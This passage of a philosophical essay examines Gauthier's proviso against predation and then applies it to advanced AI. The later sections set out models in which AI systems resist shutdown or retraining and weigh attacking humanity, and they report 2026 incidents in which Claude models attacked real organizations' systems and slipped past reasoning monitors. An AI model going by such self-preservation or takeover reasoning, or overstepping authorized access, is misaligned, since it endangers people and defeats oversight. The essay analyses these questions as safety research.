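Duffy and Kim ran three sessions of each version. Without the eleventh student, the groups came fairly close to the predicted conflict, averaging just over seven predators in the last ten rounds. Producers tended to spend too little time on defence, an average of 56%. In one session, all ten students became predators in two separate rounds, so there was nothing to take. With the eleventh student in charge, time spent on defence averaged 79% in the last ten rounds, and the number of predators averaged only 0.57.

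The students in charge weren't always content with this. All three tried cutting defence to 70%, hoping that the others would keep producing and defence could gradually fall to nothing. Each time, between four and eight of the ten turned to predation. They had been peaceful because raiding was unprofitable, and a few rounds of peace hadn't made them attached to it.

These results support the first step in the argument from waste, that people who each respond sensibly to their own incentives can get stuck in a conflict that leaves even the predators worse off. Grossman's *Make us a king* had reached a similar conclusion in theory, that when predation is effective enough, both producers and potential predators are better off under a ruler who enforces defence, even one who serves only an elite. But we can learn little from the size of the loss in the experiment, because it follows from the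 payoffs that Duffy and Kim chose.

The experiment doesn't test the step from waste to the proviso. The students didn't bargain, so there was no baseline to set, and the remedy for waste was compulsory defence, not the proviso. They also all faced the same payoffs and could each be a predator or a producer, so none had the fighter's reason for wanting strength to count.

In earlier experiments that Duffy and Kim describe, pairs of subjects divided their resources between producing and taking, and they produced less when taking became more effective. The later study *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) describes an experiment in which subjects could use what they had to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Some could also form groups and pool their resources. Forming groups didn't make subjects more cooperative and may have made the conflict worse. This is a reason for caution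 about Koons's argument that weaker people will join forces and refuse a strong person's demands, since they may also join forces to plunder someone else.

The experiment closest to the fighter's position is in *Competition or Collusion*, where some subjects (elites) have power over others (peasants) from the start. Elites can help peasants produce, but they can also seize what the peasants earn. The experiment mainly varies how freely peasants can get access to different elites, to test how wider access affects seizures and violence. Peasants who can go elsewhere might be harder to exploit, but elites might also fight over them.

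## Checking whether the proviso binds a party strong enough to take first

Elites who depend on peasants' work have some reason not to ruin them, and Gauthier's argument for the proviso relies on the same kind of dependence. The argument gives a strong party a reason to hold back only if the party gains more by cooperating than by taking, others can tell whether it is disposed to take, and it would lose more from their refusal to deal than from restraint.

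### When restraint pays

All three conditions can hold for the producer and the fighter. They make 10 units together, and he gets 4 of them under the proviso. The raid considered so far brings him 2.5 and leaves her with 2. If she refuses to deal with a raider, he can get 4 by cooperating or 2.5 by raiding, so he does better by leaving her stores alone.

He would do better still if he could raid her and then get a deal based on the raid, which would give him 5.25. The compliance argument was about whether she would refuse such a deal, but she doesn't have to be certain to refuse. If she refuses with probability *r*, a raid is worth

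2.5*r* + 5.25(1 − *r*) = 5.25 − 2.75*r*

to him, which is less than 4 once *r* exceeds about 45%.

She can refuse to work with the fighter only if she detects that he plans to cheat. Suppose he could pose as a trustworthy partner, work with her until the harvest was in, and then take 7 of the 10 units. If she detected his plan beforehand, she would refuse, and he would get only the 2.5 units from a raid. Keeping his word would get him 4 units, so honesty is better for him only if she would detect the plan more than two-thirds of the time. If he could fool her half the time, he would expect 4.75 units from the pretence.

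Gauthier assumes that people can read one another's dispositions reasonably well, but the stronger party may be harder to read than the weaker one. The producer might then be protected only against cheats who are bad at hiding their dispositions.

The effect of her refusal also depends on whether he can replace her. Suppose another producer would work with him on the same terms, even after he raided her. He could keep the half unit he gains from the raid and still collect 4 from the new partnership. Her threat to refuse would then restrain him only if the other producer refused too.

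### When a raid pays better than the proviso

Suppose the fighter gets better weapons, so that a raid brings him 4.5 and leaves the producer with 1. Under the proviso he would still get only 4, so he rejects those terms even if she would never deal with him again. If they use the raid outcome as the baseline instead, the surplus is 4.5, and an equal split of it gives him 6.75 and her 3.25 in total.

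The table adds a fighter strong enough to take everything. Like the earlier raid, the two stronger ones are invented additions to Viminitz's example.

| Fighter gets by taking | Producer is left with | Fighter gets under the proviso | Fighter and producer get by splitting from the raid | Does the threat of refusal restrain him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 5.25 and 4.75 | Yes |
| 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 6.75 and 3.25 | No |
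| 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 and 0 | No |

In the last row, the fighter can make the producer work as hard as she would in a partnership and keep all 10 units, without using any up on guards. An agreement would create no surplus, so if it left her with something, it would leave him with less. Gauthier's masters had a reason to free their slaves because coercion was wasteful, and a master whose coercion wastes nothing lacks that reason. The weaker party's bargaining position therefore depends partly on how inefficient it is to coerce her.

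Whether the fighter prefers the proviso also depends on how much his partner adds by cooperating. Suppose the two could make 12 units together instead of 10. The fighter would then get 5 under the proviso, more than the 4.5 he could get from the stronger raid. With that raid available, he prefers the proviso once their joint output exceeds 11. A fighter who would plunder a less productive partner may therefore leave a more productive one alone.

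### Acquiescence

On page 230 of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier considers a weaker party who insists on a baseline without predation. The stronger party may then no longer gain anything by dealing with her, leaving her worse off than if she had asked for less. Gauthier keeps the proviso and narrow compliance, but writes that "we subordinate them to the requirement of mutual benefit". The weaker party should then accept terms based on an unfair baseline. He calls this acquiescence and distinguishes it from compliance, which means willingly observing fair terms.

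If the producer held out for her fair share of 6 against the stronger raid, she would be left with 1 unit. Accepting the split based on the raid would give her 3.25, so she should accept it if she can get nothing better.

But Gauthier's principle supports fairer terms than these. He says a rational person complies with cooperation that is as fair as mutual benefit allows. The fighter benefits from any agreement that gives him more than 4.5, so the fairest agreement he has reason to accept gives him slightly more than 4.5 and her almost 5.5. That leaves her about half a unit short of her fair share instead of 2.75. An arbitrator who took this view would treat the raid as a limit on the terms, as Ray and Vohra treat a group's power to leave, and not as the baseline.

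The producer may have trouble getting such terms, because the fighter can be much more stubborn. He loses only a tenth of a unit by turning down an offer of 4.6 and raiding, whereas she loses 2.25 by turning down an offer of 3.25.

Her remaining leverage is that someone who only acquiesces has to be guarded. Suppose the fighter has to spend 2 of the 10 units each year enforcing the deal that gives her 3.25. That leaves him 4.75, still more than he would get by raiding. But he would do better with an even split, which would give him 5 if she kept to it without being guarded.

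A strictly narrow complier couldn't offer him this. She would count 5 as less than her fair share, so he would have to guard her under the even split as well. Against a strong opponent, someone who could commit to slightly unfair terms would do better than someone who could commit only to fair ones. Neither could get 6, because that would leave the fighter only 4, and he would rather raid.

### Superior technology

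On the next page, Gauthier admits that people with superior technology can often violate the proviso and then induce others to acquiesce. He regards technology as an ability to achieve one's ends, so he thinks having more of it is, in a sense, being more rational. His argument for the proviso assumes that the parties are equally rational, an assumption "which differences in technology deny".

The concession is large because people who need protection from predation often face someone better armed. It also fits how Gauthier describes his theory. Lehning quotes him as writing, at the end of the same discussion, that morals come from "the rational agreement of equals". If the parties aren't equals, the argument doesn't guarantee that they will reach such an agreement.

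Treating better weapons as better rationality is strange, though. A fighter with a rifle has more options than a fighter with a club, but both may choose equally well among the options they have.

Equal rationality wouldn't help the producer much in any case. When the two split the surplus equally from her baseline of 1 and his of 4.5, she gets less because he has the better fallback, not because he bargains better. To derive the proviso from the parties' equality, Gauthier would need them to be roughly equal in what they can do to each other, as well as in how they reason.

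Contractarians disagree about whether they may assume even a weaker kind of equality. Some argue that rationality itself requires the parties to an imagined contract to be in symmetrical positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thrasher objected in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint which contractarians cannot justify within their theory. Thoma defended such assumptions in 2015. But even if Thoma is right about the imagined contract, the fighter can still raid the producer in the real world, so he needs a reason to act as if he couldn't.

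### Big and Little

In an example from the debate over Gauthier's theory, two men, Big and Little, can each create one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. If they cooperate, each gets two. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive, and he does so because he cares only about himself.

Burning Little fails the absence test. Big would have had one happy day if Little had never existed, so he betters his own situation by destroying Little. But the proviso does not protect Little, because Gauthier means it to constrain people who expect to gain by cooperating with each other. Big would gain by cooperating, but not as much as by burning Little.

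Little's safety therefore depends on how useful he is compared with what Big can get by killing him. If Big could get only 1.2 happy days by burning his partner, he would spare one who gave him two and burn one who gave him 1.1. Someone who could give him nothing would have no protection. This is a familiar difficulty for contractarian theories, because some severely disabled people, future generations and animals may have little or nothing to offer those who could harm them.

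Repeated dealings would help Little for a while. Suppose the two men can make the exchange three times. If Big burns Little at the start, he gets three happy days and then one from each of the two later exchanges, for a total of five. If he cooperates throughout, he gets six. But he gets seven if he cooperates twice and burns Little in the last exchange. Little would be safer if Big never knew which exchange would be the last, and if Little's usefulness didn't decline as he got older.

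Big might also come to care about Little. Gauthier expects people who cooperate successfully to develop concern for one another, especially when they do something together that none of them could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. Many people become attached to their colleagues this way. But Big must start cooperating first, and he has a reason to burn Little on the first day. Attachment also depends on Big's psychology, and Gauthier wanted an argument that would reach people who don't care about anyone else.

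Someone would want to forbid the burning if she didn't know which of the two men she would be. Big knows which one he is, so that reasoning gives him no reason to forbid it.

### Whether weaker parties can combine

Weaker parties may be harder to prey on if they join forces. In Koons's three-person game, the two weaker people do better by killing the strong one, or confining him where he poses no threat, than by accepting a payoff of 1 each under a conflict baseline.

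This depends on whether the pair can do it. Suppose the strong person could keep raiding the pair after they refused to deal with him, leaving them with half a unit each. They would then do better to accept the 1 each that he offered, because refusing to trade wouldn't stop him from taking what he had been trying to buy.

But an alliance only needs to bring the value of the fighter's raid below the 4 units he would get under the proviso, which it may be able to do without being strong enough to defeat him. If the producer and a neighbour keep watch together and this reduces his takings from 4.5 to 3.5, he does better by accepting the proviso, as long as she refuses to deal with a raider. Her share then rises from 3.25 to 6, so she could give the neighbour up to 2.75 for the help.

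Koons thinks such alliances only limit what a strong person can claim, and he proposes to work out the limits in steps. He would first use a conflict baseline to find what any two people would agree on, which is what each pair could have without a third person. The third person may not claim so much that the other two would do better on their own. The same procedure then applies to a fourth person, and so on. The conflict baseline stays in the calculation throughout.

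In his three-person game, the proviso gives the strong person 2 and the others 3 each, for a total of 8. If that total could be divided among them in any way, the strong person could take 4 and still leave the others with 2 each, which is what they would have without him. He could therefore claim twice what the proviso gives him before the others had a reason to shut him out.

### When the strong combine

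Alliances can also be a means of predation, even if no member is especially strong alone. Koons describes how a monarch might build such an alliance in layers. He starts with a small circle of supporters who benefit from being close to him. From this position of strength, they make terms with a wider group, such as the army and the officials. The enlarged coalition then has a near monopoly on force and communications, and can dictate very favourable terms to everybody else.

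Such coalitions tend to be unstable because outsiders can tempt insiders away. Suppose three people have 7.5 units to share, and two of them take 3 each, leaving the third with 1.5. The outsider can offer one of the pair 3.5 to change sides, keeping 2.5 for himself. Both gain, and the abandoned partner, left with 1.5, can then make a similar offer. In game theory, a division belongs to the core if no group could do better by breaking away from it, and in this example the core is empty.

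A ruling coalition can protect itself by preventing outsiders from organizing. It may restrict what they say and whom they meet, which uses up resources. Koons thinks such oppression might be wasteful enough to leave even the monarch and his friends worse off than if everyone respected a ban on unstable coalitions. If so, rational people might include the ban in their idea of fairness.

A ban of this kind wouldn't stop a stable majority from exploiting a minority. Koons looks for a further reason for restraint in people's ignorance of the future. Technology and population change unpredictably, so members of the majority may later end up in a minority. If they dislike risk enough and care enough about the distant future, they may agree to give up coalitions altogether.

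They would have to dislike risk quite a lot, judging by Koons's earlier example in which two people form a bloc against a third. The pair get 3 each and the outsider gets 1.5, while all three get 2 if they bargain separately. If these figures are amounts of food, someone with an equal chance of being in each position would get an average of 2.5 with the bloc and 2 without it. She would support a ban only if avoiding the 1.5 mattered much more to her than getting the 3.

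The argument is weakest when a group can be confident of staying dominant. Koons mentions societies with deep ethnic, linguistic, cultural or religious divisions, in which one group is much larger or technically dominant. People find it hard to form alliances across such divisions, so members of the dominant group may reasonably think they are unlikely ever to become victims. He concludes that justice may be a rational choice "under favorable conditions".

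### Unfairness and the taker's reasons

A raid can be unfair by the proviso's standard even if the raider has no reason to care, because the standard doesn't depend on the parties' strength. As reproduced in *24. Morals by Agreement*, the standard is that "No person should be worse off in the initial bargaining position" than she would be with no interaction. The producer would have had 4 units without the fighter, so the fighter wrongs her by this standard whether he leaves her with 2, 1 or nothing.

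The fighter's reason to hold back changes with his strength. It disappears between the first two rows of the table, where a raid brings him 4 units. It might return after a good harvest or the arrival of a helpful neighbour. These changes don't make the raid any more or less unfair to the producer.

The producer also has to separate whether the agreement is rational from whether it is fair. Hubin and Lambeth remark that predation can make an unjust agreement rational, and this applies to her. The 3.25 she gets by acquiescing gives her a good reason to sign, but it doesn't make the terms fair.

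Gauthier can't easily separate fairness from reasons, because he wants to show that rational people have reason to accept justice. If a very strong fighter has no reason to accept the proviso, Gauthier can say that it doesn't apply to the fighter, but then he can't condemn the fighter for breaking it. Or he can say that the fighter acts unjustly without being irrational, but then he must give up the claim that justice always gives people reasons. Someone who defends the proviso on other grounds, such as a prior belief that people own their labour, doesn't face this choice.

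Even when the fighter has a reason to hold back, the reason concerns his own prospects. Suppose a man with no concern for others beats up a sleeping stranger for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's theory, his mistake, if he made one, was to act on a disposition that will lose him opportunities to cooperate. Most people would say instead that the beating was wrong because of what it did to the stranger.

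A defender of Gauthier can reply that anyone who cares about strangers already has that further reason, and that Gauthier's theory is for people who don't care about them. The reply is fair, but those people include Big, who is indifferent to Little and strong enough to do without him.

An arbitrator who finds that the fighter's raid would be unfair could award the producer 6 units and the fighter 4 if she had some way to make raiding less attractive. If the producer would refuse to deal with the fighter after a raid, a penalty of more than half a unit would be enough if the fighter were sure to be caught, or more than 2 units if he had a one-in-four chance of being caught. If the producer would acquiesce after a raid, the penalty would have to exceed 2.75 units even if the fighter were sure to be caught.

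If the arbitrator can't enforce anything, awarding the producer 6 may leave her with 1. The arbitrator would probably help the producer more by recommending 5.4 for the producer and 4.6 for the fighter. The arbitrator should also state that 0.6 of the fighter's share is a payment for not raiding, so that nobody later treats it as part of his entitlement.

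## Applying the checks to advanced AI systems

The producer could still hope for a fair deal as long as the fighter gained from working with her, she could tell what he was planning, and he lost something if she refused. The same three conditions can be checked for an AI system able to dispossess people. For such a system, "gain" means getting more of whatever its goals favour. Gauthier's argument requires an agent that pursues goals and responds to incentives, but not one that has feelings.

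### Whether restraint would pay

People currently own the computers and run the power stations that an AI system needs to keep running. A system that wanted to keep running would therefore gain by dealing with people and lose heavily if they all refused. That would change if it could run power stations and make chips without them. Even while it still needed people, some people's refusal might matter little if others were willing to deal. A system that had robbed the owner of one data centre might rent computers from another owner, just as the fighter could rob the producer and then replace her.

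It's harder to say whether people could read the system's disposition. Developers can run the same model thousands of times in invented situations and examine its internal computations, which the producer could never do with the fighter. But a system that recognizes that a situation is invented may behave differently in a real one.

Justifying a morality and predicting what a powerful agent will do are separate tasks. The debate over Gauthier's theory has produced a warning that, in such cases, wanting the justification to work can distort the prediction. Someone who hopes to derive liberal morality from rational choice may come to expect that any agent will become a cooperative liberal once it is clever enough and able to bind itself. But even Gauthier conceded that superior technology often lets people violate the proviso, and an advanced AI system might stand to us as Big stands to Little.

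The strongest opposing argument extends the argument from waste, since capable agents should be good at avoiding waste. Two agents with nothing in common could agree on terms that both prefer without fighting or haggling first. AI systems might find this easier than people do, because one program can inspect another's rules, as Danielson's programs did. An AI system that robbed people would also show other AI systems how it treats its partners.

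I think this is a good reason to expect deals, but it doesn't determine their terms. A very capable AI system might keep every agreement it made and still insist on a baseline that counted everything it could have taken.

### Why conflict is the default in Salib and Goldstein's model

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein put the case for cooperation into a formal model. They consider AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that partly conflict with ours, and have moderate power, meaning that people can't reliably control the systems but the systems can't reliably overpower humanity either.

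Under present law an AI system is its owner's property. Suppose its goals overlap with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The owner gains by shutting down the first system or retraining it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would side with the owner, which gives the system reason to disable them too. Legal penalties wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

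The model treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Each player can either attack the other, which means trying to disempower it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals. The AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI system ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

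This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000.

The figures are invented. They are based on the assumptions that an attacker can seize what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that striking is better than being struck. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would turn the game into an assurance game or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

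### Rights against deletion and rights to trade

One remedy would be to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed, while still letting owners put them to work. In the model, when people exploit an obedient system, this right raises the system's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The system then does better by obeying than by fighting, which yields 1,000, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which yields them 3,000.

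This peace is fragile. People must give up more than 1,000 to keep the system from attacking, but less than 2,000, or they would do better to leave it alone. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would meet both conditions. And because people lose whatever the AI system gains from the right, the system has reason to doubt that people will respect the right for long.

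Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. These rights would allow ordinary trade, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce that contract, but a contract not to attack would be worthless because the winner of a war could abolish the courts.

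In the model, each party gets 3 from a trade that both complete. A surprise attack yields 5,000 but ends trade, whereas peaceful parties can keep trading and will each have 5,001 after 1,667 trades. Repeated trade therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as Koons's repair did, in which peace is each party's best choice if it expects the other to be peaceful.

Getting just past 5,000 wouldn't make peace safe. If peaceful trade is worth *V* in total, a party should choose it only if it thinks the other will be peaceful with a probability above

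1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

At 5,001 it would need to be 99.9% sure. At 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, it would need to be more than 50% sure, and at 14,000 only 10%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous, which would make the required confidence very low. They also want people to grant the rights early, before any AI system is dangerous, so that AI systems have less reason to fear an attack.

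The paper overvalues future trade. It leaves out discounting, on the grounds that including it would generally only mean more trades were needed. But suppose each trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last. The expected number of trades is then 1,000. At 3 each, they are worth 3,000 in total, less than the 5,000 gained from a surprise attack. For trade to be worth more than the attack, the risk of it ending would have to be below 0.06% per trade.

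The model also gives the same 5,000 to a party that attacks on the first day and one that trades for years before attacking. If the trader could keep what it had already earned, it would weigh an attack only against future trade. An AI system's restraint would then depend on how useful it expects people to be from now on, which might decline as the system improves.

### How long people would remain useful

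Salib and Goldstein think people could stay useful even to a system that was better than them at everything. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in legal fees. Similarly, an AI system whose goal was to find prime numbers, but which was short of chips, might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time to find primes. It would gain more from their help if it could do more with that time.

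They admit that this depends on what the system is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. A system short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let people die.

The example of Alice also assumes that Betty's belongings are safe. Alice gains $200 by hiring Betty, but if nothing stopped her, she might gain far more by taking Betty's house. Suppose a worker saves an AI system 3 units a year, and the land and energy that support her would be worth 5 units to it. If she will keep those resources regardless, the system gains by hiring her, but it gains more by taking them. Comparative advantage shows that trade can bring gains, which is only one of the conditions for restraint.

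An AI system would have no reason to trade if there were almost no limits on what it could do, and little reason to avoid a war if it could win with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would achieve nothing against such a system. They think it would have to be extraordinarily powerful, because people about to lose could still destroy much of what it wanted.

Rights might also help a moderately powerful system become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. The proposal is therefore to attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much closer a breach brought the system to being uncontrollable. A system that owned property would have something to lose, so a fine could deter it.

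### The baseline these proposals assume

Contract and property rights protect whatever each party holds when those rights take effect. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people start with all the computers, and the AI system starts with its ability to work, which it can now withhold. The baseline is present holdings, except that the system's labour no longer belongs to its owner.

The right to sue for harm makes that change effective. Salib and Goldstein observe that if people could destroy AI systems at will, their offers would look more like threats than bargains. "Design this vaccine or we will delete you" is a threat if the system is entitled to go on running. If it isn't, the statement may only be an owner's decision about some software. The law has to settle whether the system has that entitlement before anyone can tell which it is. The proposal therefore presupposes a baseline without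 predation and does not derive one. It relies on courts and the prospect of trade to keep both sides from going back to force.

Salib and Goldstein aim to protect human safety, so they don't need to show that this baseline is fair. Their model assumes that each side gets 3 of the 6 units from each trade, but other splits are possible. If the AI system took 5 units and people took 1, people would still have more than 5,000 after 5,001 trades, so peace could still be better for both than a surprise attack. Rights could therefore prevent a war without producing the terms of trade that follow from the proviso.

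Elsewhere they use conflict as the baseline for measuring gains. Suppose people and an AI system are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both would accept any division that gave them more than that. Avoiding war saves the other 20%, and splitting this surplus equally gives each side 50%. If the AI system had a 90% chance of winning, the conflict baseline would be 72% for it and 8% for people, and splitting the surplus equally would give it 82% and people 18%. The AI system would get the larger share because it could probably win a war, even though nobody has attacked anyone.

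People could use the same method to improve their own terms. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI system took over. Suppose each side is equally likely to win a war, and the device would halve what a victorious system got. The system's expected payoff from war falls from 40% to 20%, and an equal split of the larger surplus from avoiding war now gives people 60%. Salib and Goldstein propose the device as a deterrent, which would protect whatever baseline is already in place. But if the parties use the expected outcome of war as their baseline, the device also raises people's share, and each side has a reason to look for more things it could destroy.

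| Arrangement | AI system's baseline | People's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rights against deletion only | Its payoff from mutual attack | Their payoff from mutual attack |
| Rights to contract, own and sue | Its own labour | What they own now, including the computers |
| Division to avoid a war with even odds | 40% of resources | 40% of resources |
| The same, with a device that halves the AI system's winnings | 20% of resources | 40% of resources |

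*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that takes up their model, agrees that without credible institutions each side would expect the other to attack, so it also uses conflict as its baseline. That is reasonable when the question is how to avoid a war. An arbitrator who wanted to exclude gains from predation would use the conflict figures only to check whether each side would keep the agreement, and would measure the shares from a different baseline.

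### A party that owes its existence to the other

The absence baseline, the obvious alternative, does not work for agents that people have made. Gauthier wrote his test for parties who could have lived apart, so the argument that follows is inferred from his wording and is not his own.

Without people, the AI system would not exist. If we count that as having nothing, then people can make it work without pay, retrain it or delete it without leaving it worse off than it would have been without them. Their treatment would leave it worse off only if it were worse than never having run, such as using the system to wreck what its goals favour.

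The system's own gains, by contrast, count as predation if it takes people's resources and leaves them worse off than they would be without it. Without people the system would not exist, so whatever it has is more than it would have had in their absence. For the same reason, it can't claim that seizing electricity to avoid being shut down is necessary to keep it from ending up worse off than it would be without people.

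This is the same problem as in the father and daughter case, and Spafford's repair seems to help. He would keep the benefit of having been created and imagine the creators absent from then on. But we would then have to decide whether the computers and power stations would remain.

Suppose a group of people would have 10 units a year without an AI system, and 30 if they and the system work together. If the people vanished and the machines kept running, the system would have 12. An equal split of the surplus gives these results:

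| How the test treats the AI system | AI system's baseline | People's baseline | AI system gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would not exist without people, but they may not force it to work | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| It would not exist without people, and they may take all it produces | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| It exists and keeps the machines | 12 | 10 | 16 | 14 |

If people can force the system to work, Gauthier's test leads to the second row. Forcing it to work leaves it no worse off than if they had never built it, so the test permits them to do this before an agreement. The third row is just as awkward for the test. If people allowed the system only 4 units, it could seize another 8 and be no better off than it would be without them, so the test would permit the dispossession it was supposed to rule out.

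If we remove the machines along with the people who made them, as we would remove a crop along with its grower, the AI system's baseline goes back to zero, because people made the system too and it can't run without machines. To get the first row, we have to treat the machines as people's products and the system as a party that owns its labour, although the same factories and laboratories produced both. The absence test can't justify that distinction, just as it couldn't settle whether the two brothers were one party or two.

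People also choose much of what an AI system wants. If they train it to be content with 1 unit, or to want nothing except to serve them, it has no complaint under a test based on preferences, just as Manny's children had none. An arbitrator would need a separate view of what makers owe the agents they make. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question by choosing rights for their effect on human safety, which seems more workable while nobody can say what, if anything, such a system is owed.

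### What the 2026 incidents show about restraint

There is now some evidence about how AI systems treat outsiders who stand in the way of a task. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

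Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and to continue the task even when it could cause harm. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying. In replays with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped once it realized its target was real, but it carried on in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

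The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but treats the incident as serious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). They found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

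These outsiders were in much the same position as Little. The models had no prospect of dealing with them and nothing to lose if they refused, so under Gauthier's argument the models had no reason to avoid harming them. Any restraint had to come from training or instructions, and it was unreliable even though the models could often describe the harm correctly.

The incidents also bear on whether people can read an AI system's disposition. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company first concluded that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, but later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. One kind of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model reasoned as if the target were simulated. Other monitors, which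 block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. The fighter's reason to be honest depended on how often the producer would detect his plans, and nobody knows how often people would detect an AI system pretending to be trustworthy.

But none of this shows how an AI system would bargain. The models weren't dividing anything with the people they harmed, and they had no holdings to increase. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. An agent that harms outsiders while trying to finish an exercise may be careless without being acquisitive, and the conflict baseline matters most when an agent is acquisitive.

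The conditions were also unusual, because the testers had asked for cyberattacks and turned off safeguards that released models have. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real situations. UK AISI notes that finding out whether a model will misbehave is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

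Bad conduct in a test should still be taken seriously. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since the model may be using the simulation as an excuse. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a system that meant to take everything once it could would have good reason to behave well while people were deciding whether to trust it.

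### Valuing the proviso or finding it useful

An AI system might respect people's holdings because its developers trained it to, or because it expects to do better that way. Its behavior can look the same for years in either case. If the producer would refuse to deal with a raider, a self-interested system in the fighter's place would forgo his original raid, and so would a system trained to care about not preying on her.

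The three systems behave differently when a raid brings more than the 4 units available under the proviso. The self-interested system then raids. A system that counts preying on someone as a loss of 1 unit raids only if it would gain more than 5 units. A system that never treats predation as an option doesn't raid, however much it would gain.

In Salib and Goldstein's scheme, an AI system obeys the law because it could otherwise lose money or freedom. They contrast these outside incentives with a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to be internally motivated to obey the law. Outside incentives have the large advantage of not requiring anyone to know what the system really wants, but they work only while people can still impose the losses.

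Training could keep working after people had lost that power, but developers would have to know that it had succeeded. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorization also suggests some regard for permission, though the model rarely checked whether it had permission. Neither finding shows that a model would leave people's property alone if it could safely take it.

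Developers would also have to choose carefully what to instil. A system trained on the exact wording of Gauthier's advantage rule could ruin people as long as it gained nothing from doing so, like the fisherman who poisons the river. A system that respected the proviso because of its training would not be evidence for Gauthier's theory. He wanted to show that any agent has reason to accept the rule, whatever its goals, but the developers would have supplied this system's reason by choosing its goals.

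People who have to live with such a system need to know where its restraint comes from so that they know what to watch. If the restraint depends on incentives, they need to notice when the system no longer needs people, and keep some means of ensuring that an attack would leave it worse off. If it depends on training, they need evidence from cases where the system could gain by taking from others and nobody could retaliate. They can't safely create a real case of this kind, and a capable system may recognize a simulated one.
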